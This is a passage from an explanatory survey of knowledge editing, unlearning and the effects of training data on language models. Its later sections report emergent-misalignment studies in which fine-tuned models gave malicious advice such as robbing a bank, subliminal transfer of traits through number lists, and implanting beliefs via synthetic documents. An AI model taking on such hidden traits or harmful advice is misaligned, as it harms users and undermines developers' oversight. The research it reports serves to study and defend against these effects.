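| LoRA | 100.0 | 23.7 | 41.7 |
| LoRA with ChainEdit | 99.9 | 65.7 | 51.0 |

ChainEdit searches Wikidata for rules, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father", and keeps those the language model rates as generally true. If an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse and makes a further edit that inserts the answer as Alice's mother. Each conclusion is a separate edit, so the higher scores don't show that the model has become better at drawing conclusions. Like the stored conclusions in a knowledge graph, these extra edits go out of date when the original fact changes again. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop in MEMIT's reliability to its trouble with several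 edits about one subject. This explanation fits the update formula, since such edits can share a key.

Some of the low scores may be due to flaws in the tests. If a model places a university in a different city than Wikidata does, it can reason correctly from an edited fact and still be marked wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore made versions of the test that drop such questions, use the model's own intermediate facts or supply the missing fact in the prompt.

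In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much more propagation in an older model, GPT-J. They grouped the facts related to each edit into those that should change and those that should not.

| Editor | Facts that should change and did (%) | Facts that should stay right but became wrong (%) |
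|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 |

The first column isn't comparable with Dong and colleagues' scores because the models and counting methods differ. The two columns show that an edit can fail to make some of the wanted changes and also cause unwanted ones. AlphaEdit produced more of the wanted changes than ROME, but also more of the unwanted ones. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to help an edit spread to related facts, did better on both measures.

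Facts with very similar keys might seem the easiest to update together. Huang and colleagues found instead that wanted changes were most common at moderate similarity, and they give a geometric reason why high similarity can hurt. If the edited matrix W′ maps keys kᵢ and kⱼ to outputs vᵢ and vⱼ, then

‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ ≤ ‖W′‖ · ‖kᵢ − kⱼ‖

where ‖W′‖ is the most that W′ can stretch any vector. Two facts with almost the same key can't receive very different outputs unless W′ stretches vectors a lot, and consequences often do need different outputs. After the edit to Acme, one answer should be "Turin" and another "Italy".

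The question about Anna is also difficult because it never mentions Acme, so the model has to work out her employer first. It may do so only in layers above the edited one, where the weights still lead from Acme to Lyon. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. In GPT-2 Large, multi-step questions used components in the middle and later layers that were inactive when the model recalled a single fact. Fitting an edit to a single question would not require changing those components. The paper proposes identifying and adapting them as well, while an earlier method, CaKE (2025), trains the model on generated multi-step questions about the new fact.

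### The reversal curse

An edited model can fail even on the edited fact itself when a question asks for it in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed Abyssal Melodies, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name the parent 79% of the time, as in "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but could name the child from the parent only 33% of the time.

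The linear associative memory shows how this can happen. Learning "A is B" adds the term v_B k_Aᵀ to the matrix. Reading the memory with the key for B then gives

(v_B k_Aᵀ) k_B = (k_A · k_B) v_B

This is close to zero if the keys hardly overlap, and it points towards B, the name already in the question, even if they do. To answer with A, the memory needs a different term, v_A k_Bᵀ, which storing "A is B" does not add. A triple in a knowledge graph doesn't have this limit because a query can start from either end.

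Training text usually states well-known facts in both directions, so a model can learn each direction separately. An edit for "The capital of France is" may then change only one of them, so that the model names Lyon as the capital of France but still completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". This limit applies to facts stored in the weights. Models can usually reverse a statement that is in the prompt, which may be one reason that stating a new fact in the prompt handles its consequences better than editing the weights.

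An edit can also weaken under conditions it was not fitted to. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) edited masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several steps and use the words on both sides of each blank. As in ordinary left-to-right models, edits worked best in an early-to-middle MLP layer at the subject's last token. Edits with one-token answers worked in both kinds of model, but edits with longer answers weakened much more in the diffusion models. The editing method fitted each change with the answer entirely blank, but generation also passes through stages where part of the answer is filled in. Including those stages in the fitting restored much of the lost performance.

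### Old facts in written reasoning

A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, uses a fact in many contexts within one response. It may restate the question, check a date and then mention the subject again in new wording. If an edit worked 95% of the time at each of ten independent steps, all ten would use the new fact only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A single lapse can affect later steps, because the old fact is then part of the text that the model uses to generate the rest of its answer. The figure only illustrates the risk, since real steps aren't independent and a model can also correct a contradiction by returning to the new fact.

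Ren and colleagues found that edited reasoning models often return to outdated knowledge while they reason. *CRANE* (2026) describes a more explicit conflict in models that process images as well as text. When an edit contradicts the picture, the model's written reasoning may cite the picture and reject the new fact, even though the edit is correctly in place. Standard tests can miss such failures because they check only the final answer or use teacher forcing. *CRANE* therefore uses another language model to read the whole chain of reasoning and check whether the new fact supports the answer.

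Rejecting the edit may not always be a failure. Most people would want the model to trust the photograph if it is real and the edit is false, but to trust the edit if it corrects an outdated fact and the photograph is old.

### Which facts ought to change

Scoring the consequences of an edit requires knowing what they should be. A common example is an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, written as the triple (Eiffel Tower, city, Rome). The triple doesn't specify how the tower came to be there, and the consequences depend on that. If engineers moved it last month, the Paris metro map probably still has a station named after it. If Gustave Eiffel built it in Rome in 1889, Paris would never have had a station of that name, and its World's Fair that year would have looked quite different.

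Hase and colleagues make this objection in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). They argue that editing a model is a form of belief revision, the problem of how to change a set of beliefs when new information contradicts some of them. Philosophers have debated this problem for decades without agreeing on a solution. The paper's 12 open problems include consequences that extend very far and facts that make others more likely without implying them. Hase and colleagues also question whether language models have beliefs that anyone could edit. They suggest judging edited models against an ideal reasoner who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule. They built a partly artificial data set on which they could compute this reasoner's conclusions, and the edited model fell well short of that standard.

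The example of Anna has the same gap. Acme may have moved its headquarters to Turin while she kept working in Lyon, so "Italy" is at best the likely answer. In Cohen and colleagues' own example, Lionel Messi moves to a new team, which by definition changes his league but only probably changes his country of residence.

Even strict rules can leave a choice. Dong and colleagues consider the rule that siblings have the same father. Suppose a model has these facts:

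- Alice's father is X.
- Carol's father is Y.

An edit now makes Alice and Carol siblings. The rule, the edit and the two old facts can't all be true. If Carol's father adopted Alice, the first fact should change, and if Alice's father adopted Carol, the second should. Logic alone can't determine which fact to change. ChainEdit's rule templates contain both options and leave the choice to a user or another program.

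A symbolic database faces the same problem. It can detect that a new triple breaks a rule and refuse the update, but someone still has to choose which old triple to delete, or write a policy for choosing. In a database, though, the conflict is visible. An edited language model may name one father for Alice in one sentence and a different one in the next, without any error being reported.

The objection makes many test scores less reliable, especially for invented edits, where no real event determines the consequences. But some failures are still errors. If Alice is Carol's sibling, then Carol is Alice's sibling whatever else the edit changes, so an edited model is wrong if its output contradicts this.

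### Editing and unlearning compared

Sometimes the aim is to remove a fact without putting another in its place, for example because it is private or dangerous. Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model without training it again from the start. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, treat unlearning and editing as versions of the same optimisation problem:

minimise L_task + λ₁ L_pres + λ₂ R

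The first term is small when the model gives the desired answers to questions about the fact. The second term is small when its other answers stay the same, and R limits the total change. The desired answer is the new fact in editing and a neutral response in unlearning.

They used GPT-4o to generate knowledge graphs for biology, economics, history and physics. Each graph had three levels, from broad topics such as the DNA double helix down to details such as the year of its discovery. They turned the facts into four-option multiple-choice questions, including reversed and multi-step questions. Then they applied AlphaEdit and an unlearning method called ReLearn to 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, using 1 to 10,000 training examples.

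Editing tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to extend beyond the target. The table gives the percentage of each kind of failure observed in open-ended answers.

| Failure | Editing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| The old fact remains | 20 | 35 |
| Related facts change by mistake | 35 | 15 |
| The model contradicts itself | 30 | 12 |

The models also tended to answer reversed questions with the old fact, even after training on many examples. Written reasoning could help an edit generalise, but it could also bring out knowledge that unlearning should have removed.

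The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. With four options, guessing gives 25% accuracy, and many of the reported accuracies are close to that. In one comparison, editing with ten examples raised accuracy to 25% while the other methods stayed at 16.7%. A score below chance may mean that a model still tends to choose the old answer, but reaching 25% is weak evidence that it has learned the new one. The paper is also inconsistent about whether editing spreads too far mostly from broad topics or from details. Luo and colleagues set up ReLearn to redirect the model to a replacement fact, so their experiments provide less evidence about removing a fact outright.

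### Suppression and erasure

A model may stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information needed to produce it. This is called *suppression*, whereas *erasure* removes the information from the weights. A user can't tell the two apart by asking ordinary questions, but a little further training may bring back a suppressed answer.

Similarly, retraining Hinton and colleagues' small 1986 network on some words partly restored others. Redundancy gives a language model another way to recover an unlearned answer, because further training might strengthen an alternative path if unlearning blocked only the main one.

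The training objective itself can favour suppression. SimNPO, a leading unlearning method, trains the model to make an unwanted answer unlikely. Let q be the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to each token of that answer. Leaving aside a constant margin, SimNPO multiplies each training step by

2q^β / (1 + q^β)

With β = 10, this factor is 1 when q = 1, about 0.52 when q = 0.9 and 0.002 when q = 0.5. The factor prevents needless damage to the model, but it also means the push almost stops once the answer has become fairly unlikely, regardless of what remains in the weights.

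Many evaluations can't detect what remains of the old fact after an edit. In *SIMU*, Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025) selected the MLP neurons that seemed most important for the unwanted facts and, within the MLP layers, changed only those neurons. With this restriction, Llama 2 7B gave more right answers on facts it was meant to keep (78%, against 72% without it) but also on those it was meant to forget (20% against 10%). Agarwal and colleagues judged both methods by the model's output, so it is unclear whether either erased anything.

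Researchers can check whether a fact remains in the model by asking about it in other words or by training a probe to read it from the activations. They can also run a recovery test, in which they briefly train the model on similar material that does not contain the forgotten facts, then ask for those facts again. If the facts return, the new material can't have supplied them, so they were probably still in the weights.

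Guessing can spoil this test, because an email address can sometimes be guessed from a person's name. Running the same test on a model that never saw the facts shows how many answers come from guessing. Failure to recover a fact is weaker evidence than success, because a different attempt might have worked. The surest way to remove the facts is to train a new model on data without them, but unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining.

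### LACUNA

Erasure would be easier to check if researchers knew which weights contained a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made this possible by planting facts in weights chosen beforehand. They used profiles of 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, and divided the people into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. They then continued training two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, on a mixture of these profiles and ordinary text. Training on a profile could change only the weights assigned to its group, while training on ordinary text could change any weight.

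The models memorised the profiles well enough for the test when each group had 5% of the weights, but not when each had only 1% or 2%. At 5%, their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to those of the original models. The test used three of the groups as the people to forget and the other three as the people to keep.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far unlearning had reversed the change from planting. They computed the AUC, the probability that a random weight from the groups holding the facts to forget scored higher than a random weight from elsewhere. The AUC is 0.5 if the changes are unrelated to where the facts are and 1 if they separate the two sets of weights perfectly. For comparison, they included a method that changes only the weights where the unwanted facts actually are, pushing the model away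 from the answers to forget and towards the answers to keep.

The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The first two columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still got right.

| Method | Facts to forget | Facts to keep | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7 | 100.0 | 0.515 |
| True locations | 1.6 | 100.0 | 0.915 |

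SimNPO removed most of the unwanted answers and kept all the others, but it chose which weights to change hardly better than chance. MemFlex, which uses gradients to decide where to act, and AlphaEdit did no better than chance. The AUC was similar for the other kinds of personal data and in the larger model. SimNPO also lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 25 to 31 points, while the method given the true locations lowered it by at most 1.5 points.

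The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the facts to forget were always of a different kind from the facts to keep, such as email addresses and licence numbers. It was set up this way because some methods did badly when the kinds matched. A real request might be to remove one person's email address and keep everyone else's.

In the recovery test for email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex were highly vulnerable, SimNPO was more robust, and the method given the true locations leaked least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise changes lead to erasure, but their other results make the link less clear. For phone and licence numbers, which are much harder to guess than email addresses, SimNPO resisted recovery just as well despite its AUC of about 0.515. The method given the true locations also uses a different objective from the others, so its advantage may not come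 only from location. Applying that objective to a random set of the same number of weights would help separate the two explanations.

It is also uncertain how well planted facts represent ordinary ones. Random, scattered weights are an unnatural place to put a fact, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be very localized. LACUNA shows that these unlearning methods fail to find the right weights when such weights exist, but it can't show that they exist for a typical fact.

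Knowing where a fact is stored may not be enough either. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also planted facts in known parts of a model. Their localization score identified those parts almost perfectly (AUC 0.981). But the part that stored a fact was the better one to update for only 17 of 36 facts, while training a LoRA correction gave the better result for 35. The best weights to change also depended on the objective. Of all the weights selected for two closely related unlearning objectives, only about 14% were selected for both.

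Qian and colleagues considered a result better if the model forgot more with less damage to its other behaviour, which doesn't measure how hard it is to recover what was forgotten. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so a fact stored in them would still be there after successful unlearning.

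## What changing the training data does to a model's knowledge

Weight edits and unlearning try to correct a model after training. Developers can also change the text that the model learns from, by removing, rewording or adding passages before training starts. Text is much easier to inspect than weights. Anyone can search a data set for statements about the capital of France, but nobody can simply look up which weights produce the model's answer.

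The usual objection is that a carefully chosen data set can still miss what goes on inside the model. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training data constrain a model's outputs.
2. Many internal arrangements can produce the same outputs.
3. The arrangement determines how knowledge generalises and what happens when someone changes it.
4. So control of the data is not control of the arrangement.

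Two spreadsheets can show the same tax rates but respond differently to the same edit. Suppose the first uses one cell to set the tax on both books and wine, the second uses a separate cell for each, and both show rates of 20. If someone changes the tax on books to 5, the tax on wine also falls to 5 in the first spreadsheet but stays at 20 in the second.

Two networks that give the same answers can also respond differently to new training data. If one computes two answers from a shared weight and the other uses a separate weight for each, training on a new passage about the tax on books changes both answers in the first network but only one in the second. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states more generally that two representations can be equivalent as far as anyone can observe and still disagree when someone intervenes on them.

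However, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Even if many arrangements fit the data, training might nearly always produce the same one. A developer who knew which data lead to which arrangement could then control the arrangement by choosing the data. The argument therefore depends on how consistently training on the same data produces the same arrangement, and on whether anyone can predict which one.

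### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clearest example of networks with identical outputs but different internals is in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which compares two small networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and computes its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Each neuron also computes a number for every pixel, so researchers can display a neuron's output as a picture too.

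One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of 15. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind the chosen pictures and occasionally added neurons. The visitors had no fixed target, and symmetrical shapes appeared in this line of pictures long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull's colour at every pixel. The trained network's picture was effectively identical to the Picbreeder skull.

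In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Changing one weight might open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer, and changing any single weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" refers to a form of redundancy in which the network has several disconnected versions of what could be one idea. "Entangled" means much the same as it does for facts.

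Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network only looks disorganised because individual neurons are the wrong coordinates, as they are for polysemantic features. They looked along other axes and moved all the weights in random directions. The bred network's skull still varied in recognisable ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape.

The training data in this experiment specified the right output for every pixel of the picture, so better coverage could not have made the trained network symmetrical inside. No text collection is nearly as complete.

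But the networks are tiny, each draws a single picture, and the paper examines only three in depth. The two skulls were also produced in very different ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered. In earlier work, the evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when researchers gave it a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, which suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether more data would help. If a network had to draw thousands of skulls, representing symmetry once might be more efficient, and language models train on highly varied text.

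The evidence for large language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. It seems to have used two separate procedures for addition. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that we can't tell from a correct answer whether the two procedures merged or the model learned to cover more cases. Nobody appears to have done the equivalent of the skull comparison with two language models.

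### The same facts in different words

In a 2023 experiment that bears more directly on factual knowledge, Allen-Zhu and Li generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model of 124 million parameters on the biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) on questions about half of the people. They then tested whether it could answer the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in its training data.

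After being trained on one biography of each person hundreds of times, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. Training a model more than five times as large on each biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem, but rewording the biographies and shuffling their sentences did.

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Questions answered correctly (%) |
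|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 41 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the activations at different points in a biography. In the model that had read one fixed version of each biography, probes predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until they reached the word just before it. This model had linked the employer to the preceding text, roughly as "born on this date, in this city, at this university, so the employer is Meta". A question that gives only the person's name contains none of those cues. In the model that had read five shuffled rewordings of each biography, probes could predict all six facts almost perfectly soon after the name, before the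 text had mentioned any of them.

All five training sets contain the same facts about the same people, so an audit that checked them for missing or false statements would find no difference. The model's behaviour on its own training text wouldn't reveal the problem either. In this respect the experiment supports the argument, but it also shows that a developer can change the arrangement by changing the data. The direction of the change makes sense, because varied wording forces the model to link the fact to the name, the only thing all the versions share. The experiment rules out only the narrower idea that choosing *which facts* the data contain is enough. A later study that used similar biographies, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), also treats variation in the text as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorised sentences.

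The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed them in with the biographies from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half of the people, even with one fixed biography per person. The texts were the same as in the run that scored 9.7%, although the model saw them in different proportions. So a developer could not have predicted the result even from a complete list of the training texts.

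Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewording the biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, significantly raised accuracy for people whose biographies appeared in only one version. A developer therefore can't judge how the model will store a passage by reading that passage alone. This may cause little trouble for well-known facts, which the web states in many ways, but facts that appear in only a few near-identical documents are more at risk.

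### New facts that leak

When developers add a fact to a finished model, the model often applies it where it doesn't belong, whereas in the biography experiments the model used a fact too rarely. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one surprising text at a time and looked for its effects elsewhere. One text claimed that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also described polluted water, sand and human skin as vermilion.

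They wrote 1,320 texts with the help of another language model. Each contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. In most runs, the text replaced one of the eight examples in each training step, for 20 to 40 steps in a row. To measure leakage, which they call priming, they used unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and computed

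priming = average over openings of P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)

A score of 1 means no change. The best predictor of a high score was a low probability for the keyword in its original text before training. Texts in which that probability was below about one in a thousand produced high scores, while texts with more predictable keywords scored close to 1. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM 2, it appeared after just three exposures, spaced 20 training steps apart.

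A ratio can exaggerate the problem, because a word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but is still very rare. But the models did produce the leaked words in their own text, sometimes in place of answers they had previously given with high confidence. Leakage was much weaker across themes, so the text about vermilion affected colours far more than countries. This fits the idea that related facts share directions in the activations, though Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism. Putting the text in the prompt instead of training on it produced a much weaker version of the pattern.

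Two remedies reduced this priming. One rewrites the text so that it leads up to the surprising word through intermediate ideas, which spreads the surprise over several words. On the 48 texts that leaked most, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original statement. The other remedy keeps the text unchanged and discards the largest 8% of the weight changes. This reduced the median priming score in PaLM 2 by 96%, and the model still largely retained the new text.

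The result for discarded weight changes is direct evidence that the data alone don't determine what a model learns. The same text, learned about equally well, had very different effects on the model depending on which weights the training method allowed to change. The rewriting remedy is evidence that developers can also control what a model learns by changing the data, and it needs only a probability from the existing model. However, these experiments used single texts and fairly small models, and only a preliminary test combined two new facts.

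### Narrow data and broad changes

Leakage can extend well beyond the theme of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. This concerns behaviour more than facts, but it is the best-studied example of training data having effects that reading the data would not reveal.

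Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that training on bad advice also causes it. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked how to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reviewers to catch bad data.

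Wang and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder trained on part of GPT-4o's original training data. One especially influential direction responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misalignment. In their explanation, the model already had a representation of such characters, and fine-tuning could easily raise the probability of bad car advice by making that representation more active, which also raised the probability of everything else associated with those characters.

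In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. They rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and misalignment emerged again. A score carries far less information than 6,000 written answers, so most of the detail of the misbehaviour must have come from the model. This is close to what the argument about arrangements predicts, because which other behaviours the new data changed depended on what earlier training had connected.

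Later studies found the same effect in models other than GPT-4o. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates between about 17% and 35% in four models trained on three data sets, while aligned versions of the same data rarely caused any misalignment.

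Researchers disagree about the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the account based on characters, and identifies the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject it. They tested 822 prompts and measured how far each was from the centre of the fine-tuning data, in the activations of the original model. If h is the activation for a prompt and c is the average for the training prompts, the distance is

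distance = 1 − (h · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖)

The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only prompted to play an evil character showed no such trend. The correlation somewhat overstates the relationship because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts in the layer where the method worked best, but the pattern appeared across many layers.

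Li and colleagues also changed the format of the data while keeping its content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Models trained on different formats also changed differently inside. The direction associated with misalignment after medical training had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction after financial training, but −0.04 with the direction after training on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

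In both accounts, the outcome depends on representations the model had before fine-tuning, but the accounts differ on how general those representations are. If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could estimate the side effects in advance. The estimate would require the model's activations, because it depends on the distance between representations, which may not be clear from the wording of two texts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning predicted roughly 20–50% of the variation between questions. The rest presumably depends on the fine-tuning data and on chance.

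Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid the side effects without changing the data. They varied how the size of the training steps rose and fell, hoping to find a set of weights that produced only the narrow behaviour. None of these schedules clearly improved behaviour elsewhere at a similar training loss. At least for this model and data set, training kept reaching similar outcomes, though other sets of weights may exist that would avoid the side effects.

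### How much clean data helps

The data still gave developers a good deal of control over emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona feature became more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, when the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Developers who check only the outputs of a model trained on mostly clean data could therefore miss the start of a change.

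Good data also reversed the effect. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned coding model on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its test answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning it on 120 good answers about health instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Correct data from another area may have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without undoing the narrow change that caused it.

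*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) cautions against taking such quick recoveries at face value. It also found at first that a few good examples removed the misalignment almost immediately, but a difference in length between the good and bad answers explained most of the effect. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The OpenAI result may have a different cause, but these experiments show that even the length of an answer can alter what a model learns, and an audit for harmful content would not check for that.

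Training on human-written data can also make a model broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets led to some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. Part of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning in general, which can weaken the effects of a model's earlier safety training.

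### Traits in text that does not mention them

In all these cases, a careful reader could have noticed that the answers were wrong or the statement was odd. That is not possible with subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the design described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), one model, the teacher, is told in its prompt that it is obsessed with cats, and then continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A second model, the student, trains only on these numbers, but it sometimes picks up the teacher's preference for cats and even answers other questions with "Purrfect!".

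Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues observed it when the teacher and the student shared a starting model. It still occurred after they filtered references to the trait out of the numbers, which suggests that the teacher passed on a pattern that only a model with similar weights would pick up.

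A short calculation, along the lines of one that Cloud and colleagues give, shows how this is possible. Let both models start from weights θ, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change εd, where d is the direction of the change. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately εJd, where the matrix J lists how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small training step to imitate those outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by

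Δθ = ηε JᵀJ d

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

d · Δθ = ηε ‖Jd‖²

When a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher and trains on the teacher's outputs, a small enough training step never moves it away from the direction in which the teacher moved, and usually moves it part of the way along. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the student started from different weights, the difference between the two models' outputs would mostly reflect their different starting weights, and we could not infer from it whether the student would acquire the teacher's trait.

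The calculation omits much of what happens in practice. Real students train for many steps on sampled text rather than on the teacher's full outputs, and in the cat experiment the trait came from a prompt rather than a change of weights. The calculation shows that transfer is possible but gives no estimate of its strength.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general the phenomenon is and attributes it to training with LoRA. It focuses on open models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service. If the paper is right, ordinary fine-tuning may carry much less of this risk. But training on the same numbers would then pass on a trait with one method and not with another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that inspecting the data is enough.

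### Leaving knowledge out from the start

How a model arranges its knowledge matters much less when the aim is to keep it from ever learning something. A developer who removes the relevant text before pretraining (the long first stage of training, on a very large text collection) doesn't need to know how the model would have stored it. If a random telephone number appears nowhere in the data, the model can't reproduce it except by luck, however its weights are arranged.

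O'Brien and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering pretraining data produces safeguards that resist tampering in models whose weights anyone can download. No operator can block requests to such a model, and a user can train it further to undo its safeguards. Further training can bring back knowledge that unlearning only suppressed, but if the model never learned the material, an attacker has to supply it.

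This makes filtering better suited to permanently removing knowledge than any weight edit or unlearning method with a known record. But it is very different from editing, because the developer has to decide what to leave out before training the model.

How completely filtering removes a fact depends on how the knowledge is spread through the text. In the synthetic biographies, a person's birth date is random, so deleting every sentence that states it removes all the information about it. The city where the person works is harder to remove because it depends entirely on the employer. If a filter removed the sentence "She was employed in Menlo Park" from one biography, the model could still learn that the woman worked at Meta and, from other people's biographies, that Meta's employees work in Menlo Park. The model might or might not combine the two facts, but the information would still be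 in the training data.

Most real knowledge can be inferred from other facts in the training data. If someone deleted every sentence that calls Paris the capital of France, the remaining text would still place the president, the parliament and the embassies there. A wider filter would catch more of this text, but it would also remove a lot of harmless knowledge about Paris. Dangerous technical knowledge may be easier to isolate when it depends on details that few documents contain than when it follows from ordinary textbooks.

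Filters also make mistakes. If a fact appears in 1,000 passages and the filter finds 99% of them, ten remain. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored much less at 100 exposures than at 1,000, so ten exposures in a huge collection may be too few for reliable recall. But Sun and colleagues found measurable effects after three exposures shortly before the test. The timing of missed passages therefore probably matters too, and a few near the end of training may have more effect than the same number at the beginning. Filtering also doesn't remove information that reaches the model later, for example in a document a user pastes into the prompt.

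### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

Developers can also use data to add a fact to a model that has finished training. In synthetic-document fine-tuning, another language model writes many documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and scripts, that all take the new fact for granted. The target model then trains on these documents the same way it trained on its original text.

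*Believe It or Not* (Slocum et al., 2025) found that training a model on documents can implant a fact more deeply than weight edits can. A deeply implanted fact holds up outside the wording used to insert it, for example when the model has to apply it or when a user disputes it. The difference makes sense because ROME, a weight-editing method, fits its change to a prompt about the subject and adjusts one matrix. Documents can state that Lyon is the capital of France, describe a minister taking the train to Lyon, and mention Paris as the former capital. Training on them can adjust every layer, including those that a multi-step question uses and those that lead from "Lyon" back to "France".

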